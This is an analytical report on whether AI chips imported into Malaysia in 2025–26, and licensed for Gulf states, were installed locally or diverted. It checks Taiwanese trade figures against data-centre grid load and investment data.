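If trade in other goods stayed at about $1.5 billion a month, Malaysia imported around $1.1 billion of computer hardware a month in the winter of 2025–26 and a little over $2 billion a month in the spring. These rough estimates are too high if the other trade grew. Even so, import levels that looked extraordinary in March 2025 seem to have become fairly typical a year later.

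The growth had moved to Singapore. Taiwan's exports there tripled between April 2025 and May 2026. From March to May 2026 they totalled $23.7 billion, more than twice the $11.1 billion that went to Malaysia. The Malaysian series alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the region's boom had levelled off in 2025. Some of the exports to Singapore must be chips and materials for its own electronics industry. AI servers probably make up a good part of the increase, but the series covers all goods, so it can't confirm this. Servers sent to Singapore also don't necessarily stay there, because some shipments to Johor pass through the island.

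One possible reason for the shift is that Malaysia began requiring permits for onward shipments of American AI chips in July 2025, but the timing does not fit very well. Malaysia's imports from Taiwan were high in August, and Singapore's monthly total did not clearly exceed Malaysia's until later.

Taiwan's exports to the rest of ASEAN (Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines and the smaller members) also grew, from about $3.2 billion in April 2025 to $3.7 billion in August, $3.9 billion in February 2026 and $5.8 billion in May. Imports of Taiwanese components into Vietnam are weak evidence of data centres there, because a large part of the country's trade is manufacturing. According to Federal Reserve data, Vietnam's exports under the three codes for computer hardware roughly quadrupled between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2025, and almost three-quarters of them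 went to countries other than the United States.

Taiwan's exports to ASEAN reached $18.5 billion in October 2026, up 83.8 per cent on the year, according to 何 (2026), in *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*. Beatrice Tsai, head of statistics at Taiwan's finance ministry, attributed the changing mix of export destinations to demand for AI and to companies reorganising their supply chains under US–Chinese trade tension. Growth had been 90.8 per cent in May but 42.2 per cent in August. The ministry's growth rate implies exports of $10.0 billion in October 2025, whereas the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center gives $10.7 billion, so the two series are close but not interchangeable.

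### Buying ahead of the Diffusion Rule

Companies that expected the Diffusion Rule to cap imports of computing power had good reason to take delivery before 15 May 2025. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia fit this pattern, peaking in April and falling by 38 per cent in May. If companies had only moved purchases forward, the average over a longer period should have been about the same as without the rule. Taiwan's exports averaged $3.2 billion a month from March to June, close to the $3.3 billion average from August to November, when the rule was no longer a threat.

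But the rule put most of Malaysia's neighbours in the same middle tier, and their figures do not show the same pattern. Taiwan's exports to the rest of ASEAN rose from $6.2 billion in April to $7.2 billion in May, while its exports to Malaysia fell by $1.6 billion. There could still have been a rush if Malaysia had more large data-centre projects waiting for servers, or if other goods masked a smaller rush elsewhere. Still, the rule is a less complete explanation than it would appear from the Malaysian figures alone.

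The rule also cannot explain how the surge began, because the US government published it in January 2025, more than a year after the jump of December 2023. World imports under the three computer codes fell slightly between October 2023 and February 2024, so the first jump does not look like part of a global boom. Its timing better fits the controls of autumn 2023, which gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to rent machines in Malaysia and smugglers a stronger reason to route chips through it. The trade figures would look the same in both cases.

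The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip also came in the peak month, on 9 April 2025. Epoch AI regards it as an added incentive to smuggle, but it is unlikely to have caused much of April's record, since companies usually order servers well before they receive them. Chinese buyers seem to have rushed to import chips before the decision. Imports by China and Hong Kong under the three codes rose from $8.8 billion in February to $18.7 billion in March, then fell to $9.6 billion by June.

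### Tariffs and new chips

In the first half of 2025, US importers were also buying early to avoid new tariffs. Taiwan's finance ministry gave this as one reason for a 51.4 per cent rise in exports to the United States, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Exports to ASEAN rose by 31.4 per cent, to $55.6 billion, which the ministry linked to shipments of communications equipment, audiovisual products and electronic components.

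An American tariff raises the price of a server in Texas but not in Johor. Tariffs could therefore have raised Taiwan's exports to Malaysia only if Malaysian factories were finishing the servers for American buyers, or if Taiwanese makers expected Malaysian goods to face a lower tariff than Taiwanese goods. In either case, the tariff explanation requires large server exports from Malaysia to the United States.

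New chips are a more convincing explanation, at least for March. A wave of deliveries of Nvidia's more expensive Blackwell chips would push up many countries' imports at the same time, and world imports under the three codes did rise by 48 per cent, from $35.4 billion in February 2025 to $52.3 billion in March. Part of this was the Chinese buying described above, but American imports also rose by a third that month. Malaysia's jump in March therefore partly reflected a worldwide increase.

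The two explanations overlap in May. American imports of Taiwanese machines under customs code 8471.50 nearly tripled that month, from $2.1 billion to $5.9 billion, and reached $8.9 billion in July. Server makers had limited supplies of the newest chips, and may have filled Malaysian orders before the deadline and American orders afterwards. In that case, the drop in Malaysia's imports reflects the timing of deliveries and not necessarily a fall in demand.

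### Server factories in Malaysia

Heim also suggested that goods might be processed in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere, which would raise the country's imports without adding to its computing power. The low figure for parts is only weak evidence against this. Taiwan exported $61 million of computer parts to Malaysia in March 2025, equal to about 3 per cent of its exports of computer systems, which suggests that most of the goods arrived complete. However, "computer systems" means heading 8471, which includes 8471.80, the code Taiwanese exporters appear to use for accelerator boards. Shipments recorded as computer systems could therefore be boards on their way to a server factory.

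Malaysia's exports are a better check. According to UN figures in Trading Economics' *Malaysia Exports of machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers to United States*, Malaysia sold the United States $4.2 billion of computers and $1.6 billion of parts for office machines and computers in 2025. That full-year total of $5.8 billion is less than the $6.45 billion of computer hardware that Taiwan reportedly sent to Malaysia in the first four months. Exports to the United States therefore could not account for all the imports, even if they had consisted entirely of AI servers, which are worth more than the boards inside them.

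Most of that trade was not new either. The Star's *E&E exports to US rise to RM325bil for last year* (2025) reports that electrical and electronic products made up 60.4 per cent of Malaysia's RM198.9 billion of exports to the United States in 2024, and that office machines and data-processing equipment made up 16.9 per cent of those products, or about RM20 billion ($4.4 billion). This category is broader than the two in the UN figures, so a fairer comparison adds to those figures the $1.3 billion of printing machinery that Malaysia sold to the United States in 2025. On that basis, exports grew by roughly $2.7 billion in 2025. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia grew by more than $14 billion in the same year, judging by ING's growth rate and the monthly totals. Assembly for the American market was therefore at most a modest part of the 2025 surge, so tariffs can't explain a large part of it either.

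Servers could also have gone to other countries. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2026) puts re-exports in 2025 at RM366.8 billion, up 25.1 per cent, while exports of domestically produced goods grew by only 2.2 per cent. Re-exports rose by about RM74 billion, or $17 billion, which is more than enough to include all the additional goods from Taiwan. But re-exports include goods as different as fuel and phones, and the total doesn't show which goods caused the increase. The increase is consistent with both lawful forwarding and diversion of servers, but it isn't evidence that either happened.

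Statistics on capital goods, meaning equipment such as machinery and computers, suggest that imported servers were being installed in Malaysia. The country imported RM22.7 billion of capital goods in May 2025, 63.7 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2025). In December it imported RM15.3 billion, 11.8 per cent less than a year earlier. Finished servers would normally count as capital goods and boards as intermediate goods, so the rise in May suggests that many complete machines were arriving. However, statisticians sort goods by type and do not check what the buyer does with them, so a server that left the country a week later would still have counted.

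### Malaysia's export boom in 2026

The balance between imports and exports then changed. In December 2025 Malaysia's electronics exports to the United States were already RM8.6 billion (about $2 billion), or 73.2 per cent, higher than a year before, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026). Computers and parts averaged less than half a billion dollars a month over the year, so most of the increase was probably semiconductors, unless server shipments were bunched at the end of the year.

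Malaysia's trade surplus rose from RM0.8 billion in May 2025 to RM40.4 billion a year later because exports grew by 45.3 per cent and imports by only 14.1 per cent, the Department of Statistics Malaysia reported. In September 2026 exports were up 54.5 per cent from a year earlier, the fastest growth in five years, which DIGITIMES's *AI需求帶動大馬出口創新高 9月年增54.5%* (2026) attributed to demand for AI products.

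It is less clear what Malaysia was exporting. VietnamPlus' *Malaysia's trade surges amid AI boom* reports that Malaysia exported RM319 billion of "AI-enabling products" in the first months of 2026, or 52.4 per cent of all its exports. A category this large must include many ordinary chips and components. The Malaysian bank MBSB explained the benefit to Malaysia as demand from Taiwan and China for intermediate goods, without mentioning data centres. Business Today's *Taiwan's Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia's E&E Sector* (2026) singled out the assembly, testing and packaging of semiconductors.

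Trade with Taiwan fits that description. In April 2025 Taiwan sold Malaysia $2.7 billion more than it bought. By May 2026 the difference was only $0.3 billion, because Taiwan's purchases from Malaysia had doubled to $3.2 billion. Much of the trade now seems to consist of manufacturers sending components in both directions. Computing power could still have been accumulating in Malaysia. If Malaysia imports $2 billion of AI servers for Johor in a month and exports $2 billion of packaged chips, its trade is balanced in dollars even though the servers stay in Johor.

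## Checking imports against data-centre capacity and electricity use

Electricity data can help show whether the imported servers stayed in Malaysia, because an AI server with eight chips draws around 10 kilowatts under heavy load, and a utility meters that power. If a country has imported many more AI chips than its data centres can power, some of the chips must be in storage or in another country. If its data centres have enough capacity for all of them, the chips could have been installed there. SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025) called Malaysia a "redistribution hub" based on import totals alone. The simplest way to test such a claim is to compare those totals with power capacity.

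### From dollars to chips and megawatts

The test uses two formulas:

Chips = import value × AI share ÷ price per installed chip

IT load = chips × power per chip

The AI share is the fraction of import value that comes from AI hardware. Customs records the value of whole servers, so the price per installed chip is the price of a server divided by the number of AI chips in it.

This price is based partly on imports by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that operates in Malaysia. Epoch AI quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. That comes to about $34,000 per chip, though the figure is only approximate because both totals are minimums. Epoch AI found a similar price in public listings for H100 servers, which generally cost about $35,000 per chip.

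Estimates of a data centre's electricity use start with the rated maximum power of its chips, which is 700 watts for the H100 and about 1,000 watts for the B200. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling system also need electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, or 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and 2 kilowatts for each B200. One check on this estimate is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle in the United States, which, according to Epoch AI, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

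A range of 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip is therefore reasonable for comparison with utility data, which include the electricity used for cooling. The range is somewhat high for IT load, which excludes cooling, since the H100 server's 10 kilowatts come to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

Malaysia reportedly received $6.45 billion of "GPU imports" from Taiwan between January and April 2025. If all of that was AI hardware at $34,000 per chip, it would amount to about 190,000 chips, which would need between 285 and 380 megawatts to run.

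### How much the result depends on the inputs

The true AI share is below 100 per cent, because the customs codes also cover ordinary computers. The "GPU" series stood at about $56 million in March 2023, before the surge, which suggests how much ordinary trade it contains. Four months at that rate would be $224 million, or 3.5 per cent of the total for early 2025. Ordinary trade has probably grown since then, because new data centres also buy ordinary servers for storage and websites. An AI share of 70 per cent is a cautious low estimate.

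Prices vary more. Epoch AI cites an estimate that by 2025 the largest cloud companies paid about $190,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, or $24,000 per chip. Estimates for the GB200 rack, which holds 72 chips of the B200 generation, run from $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per chip for the later GB300 rack, but Nvidia only began shipping that generation in mid-2025, too late for these imports. Bare chips and boards cost less than finished servers, so the same import value would cover more of them.

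| Assumptions for the $6.45 billion | AI share | Price per chip | Power per chip | Chips | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's average price, low power | 100% | $34,000 | 1.5 kW | 190,000 | 285 MW |
| Megaspeed's average price, high power | 100% | $34,000 | 2 kW | 190,000 | 380 MW |
| H100 servers at a large buyer's price | 100% | $24,000 | 1.5 kW | 269,000 | 400 MW |
| GB200 racks, lowest estimate | 100% | $36,000 | 2 kW | 179,000 | 360 MW |
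| GB200 racks, highest estimate | 100% | $49,000 | 2 kW | 132,000 | 265 MW |
| Megaspeed's average price, much ordinary hardware | 70% | $34,000 | 1.5 kW | 133,000 | 200 MW |
| GB200 racks, highest estimate, much ordinary hardware | 70% | $49,000 | 2 kW | 92,000 | 185 MW |

The number of chips varies by a factor of almost three, from 92,000 to 269,000, but the power needed varies by a factor of just over two. Newer chips cost more, so the same budget buys fewer of them, but each draws more electricity, which partly offsets the difference. At $34,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, $1 billion of H100 servers needs 44 megawatts, while $1 billion of GB200 racks needs between 41 and 56 megawatts. An analyst who doesn't know which chips a country bought can therefore still estimate the power they need, using a rule of thumb of 45 megawatts per $1 billion.

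Computing power is much harder to infer. If the $6.45 billion had bought only H100s at Megaspeed's average price, Malaysia would have received 190,000 H100-equivalents. If it had bought only GB200 racks, Malaysia would have received 330,000 to 450,000, because each chip in those racks counts as about 2.5 H100s.

The actual shipments were probably a mixture of chip generations. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia said Blackwell chips, which include the B200, made up nearly 70 per cent of its data-centre computing sales in the quarter to April 2025. If Malaysia's imports had the same mix by value, and Blackwell chips cost $42,500 each and H100s $34,000, the country would have received about 163,000 chips. These would be equivalent to about 320,000 H100s and need about 300 megawatts.

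That is a lot of computing power for one country to import in four months. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in the world had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 and 300,000 in June.

### Malaysia's capacity and the load on its grid

Published figures for Malaysia's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of more than three because they measure different things. The largest are for connected capacity, the maximum power that projects' grid connections allow. *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (The Star, 2026) reports that Tenaga Nasional Bhd (TNB), peninsular Malaysia's electricity utility, had 36 data-centre projects with a combined maximum demand of 4.5 gigawatts early in 2026. The industry's figure for live capacity, meaning space that is ready for servers, was 1.4 gigawatts in November 2026, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb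 chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

Load is the power that data centres actually draw. It is the most useful of these figures because a finished hall may be empty, and because TNB has reported load often enough to form a time series.

| Period | Data-centre load on TNB's grid |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | 190 MW |
| September 2024 | 248 MW |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 484 MW |
| June 2025 | 503 MW |
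| September 2025 | 710 MW |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about 847 MW |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,050 MW |

The figures for 2024 come from The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024), and those for June and September 2025 come from Focus Malaysia's *Data centres power up Malaysia’s electricity demand outlook into 2026*. The figures for the first and fourth quarters of 2025 are calculated from the growth rates The Star published with the 2026 figure, which were 117 per cent in a year and 24 per cent in a quarter.

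Malaysia's data centres had enough grid capacity to run the chips imported in early 2025. Focus Malaysia reported that by September developers had completed 29 projects with 3,800 megawatts of connected capacity, half of which had come into service since January, so about 1,900 megawatts were connected at the start of the year. Data centres drew 484 megawatts in the first quarter, leaving about 1,400 megawatts unused, several times what the new chips needed.

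Finished data halls were probably scarcer than connected power. The 1.4 gigawatts of live capacity in November 2026 is less than a third of the 4.5 gigawatts connected earlier that year. If the same proportion held at the start of 2025, about 590 megawatts was ready for servers, and most of it was already in use. In that case, Malaysia could not have switched on all 190,000 chips in the spring of 2025, and many would have had to wait for new halls.

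The load figures fit such a delay. Imports peaked in April 2025, but the load in June was only about 20 megawatts higher than in the first quarter. It then rose by 207 megawatts between June and September, and by another 340 megawatts by the first quarter of 2026. The total increase after June, 547 megawatts, is more than the 285 to 380 megawatts needed for the January to April imports. So the simple test supports buildout for those four months if one allows up to a year for installation.

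Malaysia's imports are harder to reconcile with its data-centre capacity for 2025 as a whole. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia averaged about $3 billion a month from May to December, assuming July was a typical month. Subtracting $1.5 billion a month for other goods leaves about $12 billion of computer hardware over those eight months, which brings the total for the year to roughly $18 billion. At Megaspeed's average price, that would buy about 530,000 chips, which would need between 800 and 1,060 megawatts.

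Data-centre load rose by 566 megawatts between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Measured from September 2024, the increase was about 800 megawatts, but some of that came from chips imported before 2025 and from ordinary servers. These figures suggest that somewhat more than half of the year's imported chips were running by early 2026, or three-quarters at most.

This gap is weak evidence, because the $18 billion is a rough residual. If only 70 per cent of it was AI hardware, the power needed falls to between 560 and 740 megawatts, and most of the gap disappears. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out servers that reached Malaysia from Singapore, Mexico or the United States. The method is even less reliable for 2026, because trade in electronic components between Taiwan and Malaysia has grown so much.

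### The load after the first quarter of 2026

Malaysian data centres' electricity use kept rising during 2026. AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reports that they accounted for a record 9.3 per cent of power consumption in the second week of August, compared with an average of 7 per cent so far that year. Peak demand on the peninsula's grid up to April was 21,469 megawatts. If average demand was about three-quarters of that, data centres used an average of about 1.1 gigawatts over the year to August, close to TNB's first-quarter figure, and about 1.5 gigawatts in the record week.

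Some of the increase in August came from cooling rather than new servers. Siti Safinah Salleh, chief executive of Malaysia's Energy Commission, said the hotter weather meant that cooling systems needed "a lot more energy". The load in one hot week is therefore a poor basis for estimating the number of chips.

The August estimate slightly exceeds the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity that the industry reports, probably because operators usually quote IT load, while metered use also includes cooling. If so, Malaysia's operating data centres were fairly full by mid-2026.

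### How much of the capacity is for AI

TNB's load figures do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones. A GB200 rack can draw about 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while a rack of ordinary servers often draws 10 kilowatts or less. Operators therefore can't simply put GB200 racks in an older hall, even if the building has enough total power.

The mix of companies investing in Malaysia suggests that its data centres are used for both AI and other computing. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* names TikTok, Nvidia and Microsoft as investors in Johor, and AsiaOne lists Amazon as another large investor in the country. Microsoft and Amazon sell storage and ordinary computing as well as AI, and TikTok needs servers to store and deliver video. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL, by contrast, is one of Nvidia's cloud partners and so deals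 mainly in AI chips. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market, but the estimate does not show what kind of servers those customers use.

Malaysia's 1,050 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026 could run 260,000 to 350,000 AI chips if half of the power went to AI, or 525,000 to 700,000 if all of it did. The computer hardware that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 would contain about 670,000 AI chips if it was all AI servers at Megaspeed's average price. Whether Malaysia was running most of its imported chips or less than half of them therefore depends largely on the share of power that went to AI, which nobody publishes.

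### Johor and the evidence of investment

Johor is the centre of Malaysia's data-centre boom, with 76 of the country's 187 operational and planned sites. Pinsent Masons ranks it as the sixth-largest data-centre market in the Asia-Pacific region. The number of sites shows where to look, but it is a poor guide to power demand because it counts a small server hall the same as a campus of several hundred megawatts and includes projects that may never open. Data-centre construction has led to protests in Johor and other states.

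Approved investment in data centres has grown even faster than their electricity use. Teoh reports that data centres accounted for RM1.25 billion of approved investments in 2021, or 0.4 per cent of the national total. In the first half of 2026 alone, the figure was RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion), or 43.9 per cent. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data-centre investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

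According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion, including chips, for 1.1 gigawatts of capacity. At that rate, $23 billion would pay for roughly 0.7 gigawatts of fully equipped AI data centres, and $100 billion for about 3 gigawatts. Malaysia had 1.4 gigawatts of live capacity in November 2026, and part of that holds cheaper ordinary servers. Much of the approved investment has therefore probably not yet turned into working machines, which is normal because companies spend the money over several years. The approvals also do not show how much of each project's budget is for chips, which a tenant may buy separately.

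Official economic statistics provide some evidence that data centres are being built. Malaysia's construction sector grew by 6.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Services grew by 5.9 per cent, which the central bank linked partly to demand for data centres. Both figures also cover many other activities.

TNB's pipeline of data-centre projects had reached 8.3 gigawatts by early 2026, and the trade ministry was reviewing 16 further applications for very large sites. The Energy Commission expects that data centres could account for up to 31 per cent of the peninsula's power demand by 2035.

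### Satellite images and data on individual sites

Governments and companies have an interest in announcing large numbers, so independent evidence is valuable. Satellite images show whether a building exists, whether it has a substation and how many cooling units stand on or around it. Because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, an analyst can estimate a site's power capacity from the number and size of the cooling units. The analyst can also date the construction of each hall by comparing successive images. The images cannot show the servers inside, so an empty hall with its cooling installed looks much like a full one.

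Epoch AI keeps data on individual AI data centres, but its coverage is best for the largest American sites. The sites that have ranked as the largest in its data since 2024 include Colossus 1, New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus, all in the United States. Malaysia's chips are spread over many smaller sites, which can add up to a large total, so a low figure for Malaysia in such a database would not prove that the chips were not there. When Federal Reserve staff used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, they likewise treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data covered only some of China's systems.

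For Malaysia, the most informative study would combine images with electricity records for each site. If a company had imported 20,000 chips for one hall, and a year later that hall drew only 3 megawatts, most of the chips could not be running there. The mismatch would not show in national totals, because growth at other sites would hide it.

### Why sufficient capacity does not rule out diversion

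Capacity and electricity figures can show that a country has enough power to run all its imported chips, but not that it installed them, because other machines may be using the electricity. For example, Malaysia might import 100,000 AI chips, and traders might send 30,000 of them on to China. If cloud companies then installed ordinary servers that used the 60 megawatts those 30,000 chips would have used, the national load would be the same as if all the AI chips were in place.

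The amounts that may have been diverted are also small compared with the uncertainty in the test. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025 and finds a pattern that could reflect about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At Megaspeed's average price, that would be 88,000 chips needing 130 to 175 megawatts. Lowering the assumed AI share of Malaysia's 2025 imports from 100 to 70 per cent reduces the expected load by 240 to 320 megawatts, so the comparison could miss diversion on the scale Juniewicz describes.

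Single shipments are even smaller. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a shipment that authorities suspected of violating export controls. At $34,000 per chip, a $12.2 million shipment would have held about 360 chips, which would have drawn less than 1 megawatt.

The test can also miss chips that leave the country after a year or two of use. Removing them lowers electricity use, but new servers elsewhere in the country raise it by more, so the national total keeps rising.

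Diverting chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary inside Malaysia does not reduce the country's electricity use, so finding those cases requires records of who holds and uses the chips. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and its regulations do not require data centres to name their end users. In December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

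Comparing imports with electricity use still limits how much diversion is plausible. If traders had sent nearly all of the servers imported in 2025 on to China, there would need to be another explanation for why the electricity use of Malaysia's data centres more than doubled in a year. Ordinary cloud computing could explain part of that growth, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since companies were also investing heavily in AI. The electricity data are therefore strong evidence that Malaysia was not mainly a transit point, but they do little to rule out that a tenth or a fifth of the chips were sent on.

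### Why a shortfall may only mean chips waiting for power

There can also be innocent reasons why imported chips are not yet using electricity. Epoch AI's sales data cover chips that are ready for installation, which it notes may take additional time to come online. A buyer may have ordered the chips a year ahead to secure a place in the queue, and then the data hall, its cooling system or its grid connection was late.

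Data centres have filled up more slowly than TNB forecast. In late 2024 its management expected the load to reach 60 to 70 per cent of connected capacity by the end of the year. About 1,900 megawatts were connected at the start of 2025, so the forecast implied a load of at least 1,140 megawatts. The actual load in the first quarter of 2025 was less than half of that, and in September 2025 it was still 19 per cent of connected capacity.

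The country as a whole does not seem short of power. Zulkifli (2026), in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data*, reports an assurance that the national supply will suffice for the next two years despite demand from data centres. Gary Goh of Sprint DC Consulting, quoted by AsiaOne, also saw no near-term shortage. But the margin may shrink, because no new gas-fired plants will open in 2026 or 2027. The economy minister expects the country to need another 9 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity by 2032.

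Individual projects can lack power even when the country has enough. YTL Power, which runs the YTL group's data centres, wants to expand them to 2.4 gigawatts. Analysts at MBSB Research consider obtaining more electricity one of the main obstacles (Ahmad Tarmizi, 2026, *YTL Power berdepan cabaran bekalan elektrik bagi perluasan pusat data*). The Singapore-based operator DayOne and TNB's generating company are exploring up to 1.5 gigawatts of dedicated generation at a planned site in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur (Telecompaper, *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply*). Developers would have less reason to consider their own power stations if they could get as much electricity as they wanted from the grid.

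Working servers may also draw less power than the formula assumes. Rated power is a maximum, and chips use less when they are waiting for data or when customer demand is low. If a data centre's chips ran at 70 per cent of their assumed power on average, a load of 700 megawatts would correspond to 1,000 megawatts of installed hardware. This alone could explain much of the gap for 2025.

However, waiting is expensive, so the explanation becomes less convincing with time. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. If the cost is spread evenly over that period, leaving $1 billion of servers idle costs between $170 million and $330 million a year. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026. An owner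 with chips but no power could therefore find buyers elsewhere. A six-month delay is easy to believe, but if a company said it still had tens of thousands of chips in a warehouse two years after importing them, an inspector would have good reason to ask to see them.

Since November 2026, Malaysia's data-centre capacity has become more likely to overstate its stock of chips, because most shipments now need a US licence and powered halls may stand empty. Teoh reports that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres while they waited for clarity about American policy. One investment banker said that a data centre cannot offer any computing "if the GPUs can't come in".

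### Malaysia's share of the world's AI chips

The world's total AI computing power has grown so fast that estimates go out of date within months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that estimate to 8 January 2026 and adds that the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power.

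Later Epoch AI publications imply a higher figure. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million. Epoch AI's study of smuggling describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, which implies about 22 million. Both percentages are rounded, so the two estimates are roughly consistent.

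Malaysia's recorded imports put an upper limit on its share of this stock. Its "GPU imports" from Taiwan were $4.9 billion in 2024, and its imports of computer hardware from Taiwan were perhaps $18 billion in 2025. Counting all of this as AI servers that stayed in Malaysia gives about 670,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 if the chips were all H100s, and 1.2 million if those imported in 2025 were all B200s in racks. That is between 3 and 6 per cent of the world stock.

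Electricity use gives a second upper limit on Malaysia's AI computing power, one that does not depend on trade figures. Malaysian data centres drew about 847 megawatts in the fourth quarter of 2025. If all of it had gone to AI chips, it could have run 565,000 H100s, or B200s with the computing power of 1.06 million H100s, which is between 3 and 5 per cent of the world stock. The share was probably closer to 1.3 to 2.6 per cent, which assumes that half of the load was for AI.

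Epoch AI's *AI chips* provides another comparison. In its explorer of AI chip imports, launched in October 2026, the group estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries, and Malaysia might therefore hold anything from a fourteenth to a third of that remainder. The explorer relies on customs records, so it may share some of the errors in the import figures and is not a fully independent check.

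The world's total AI computing power has kept growing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it passed 40 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2026. By July, AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even if Malaysia used all of its 1.4 gigawatts for AI, that would be 7 per cent of a world total of 20 gigawatts, and less of any higher total. To keep a constant share, Malaysia would have to add chips as fast as the United States does.

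## The Gulf states: licences, announced deals and recorded deliveries

Most buyers in Malaysia needed no US licence for AI chips until November 2026, so outsiders had to estimate the country's stock from import totals and electricity use. The evidence for the Gulf is better because exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia or Qatar since the autumn of 2023. An application names the buyer, the end users and the quantity, so an approval limits how many chips a particular company can lawfully receive. Outsiders learn that limit when the US government or the company publishes the approval, whereas customs totals don't show the number of chips.

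News coverage of the Gulf often confuses the numbers of chips announced, licensed, delivered and running. Announced chips are part of a plan or an agreement between governments, which may run for many years and may not oblige anyone to buy. The licensed number is the most that an exporter may ship. Delivered chips have arrived in the country, and running chips are operating in a data centre. Each number is normally smaller than the one before it, and in the Gulf the gaps have been very large.

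The figures also come in different units. Governments announce gigawatts, licences specify numbers of chips, and customs offices report dollars. Most of the chips that the United States is known to have licensed for the Gulf in 2025 were Nvidia GB300s, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, the same as a B200. A GB300 is rated at up to 1,400 watts and needs roughly 2 to 2.8 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. Each chip costs about $53,000 at the rack price Apple reportedly paid.

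### The agreements of May 2025

The largest figures date from President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which would be the largest outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in US data centres in return for access to American chips.

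A 5-gigawatt campus could hold 1.8 to 2.5 million GB300s, or 4.5 to 6.3 million H100-equivalents. That would equal a fifth to just over a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The two governments also discussed a yearly quota, which Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* puts at up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips, a fifth of them for G42. At $53,000 each, 500,000 chips would cost about $26 billion, nearly as much as all the goods the United States sold to the UAE in 2025.

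In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia and the state-backed company Humain announced in the same month that Humain would install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s.

### Licences for Microsoft, G42 and Humain

Microsoft has published the most detailed figures. In November 2025 it said that licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed another 60,400 A100-equivalents, as GB300s. These numbers look large because they are measured in A100s, which date from 2020. The two batches are equivalent to about 6,500 and 18,000 H100s, and the second would consist of only about 7,000 physical chips.

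Anyone who assumed that Microsoft spent its whole UAE data-centre investment on AI chips would overestimate their number several times over. The company expected its capital spending on these data centres to exceed $4.6 billion between 2023 and the end of 2025. The first batch of chips would have cost about $220 million if it had consisted entirely of H100s at Megaspeed's average price, and the GB300s would add about $380 million. Together they would account for roughly an eighth of the spending, even if all of them had arrived by December. The rest presumably went on buildings, power equipment and ordinary cloud servers.

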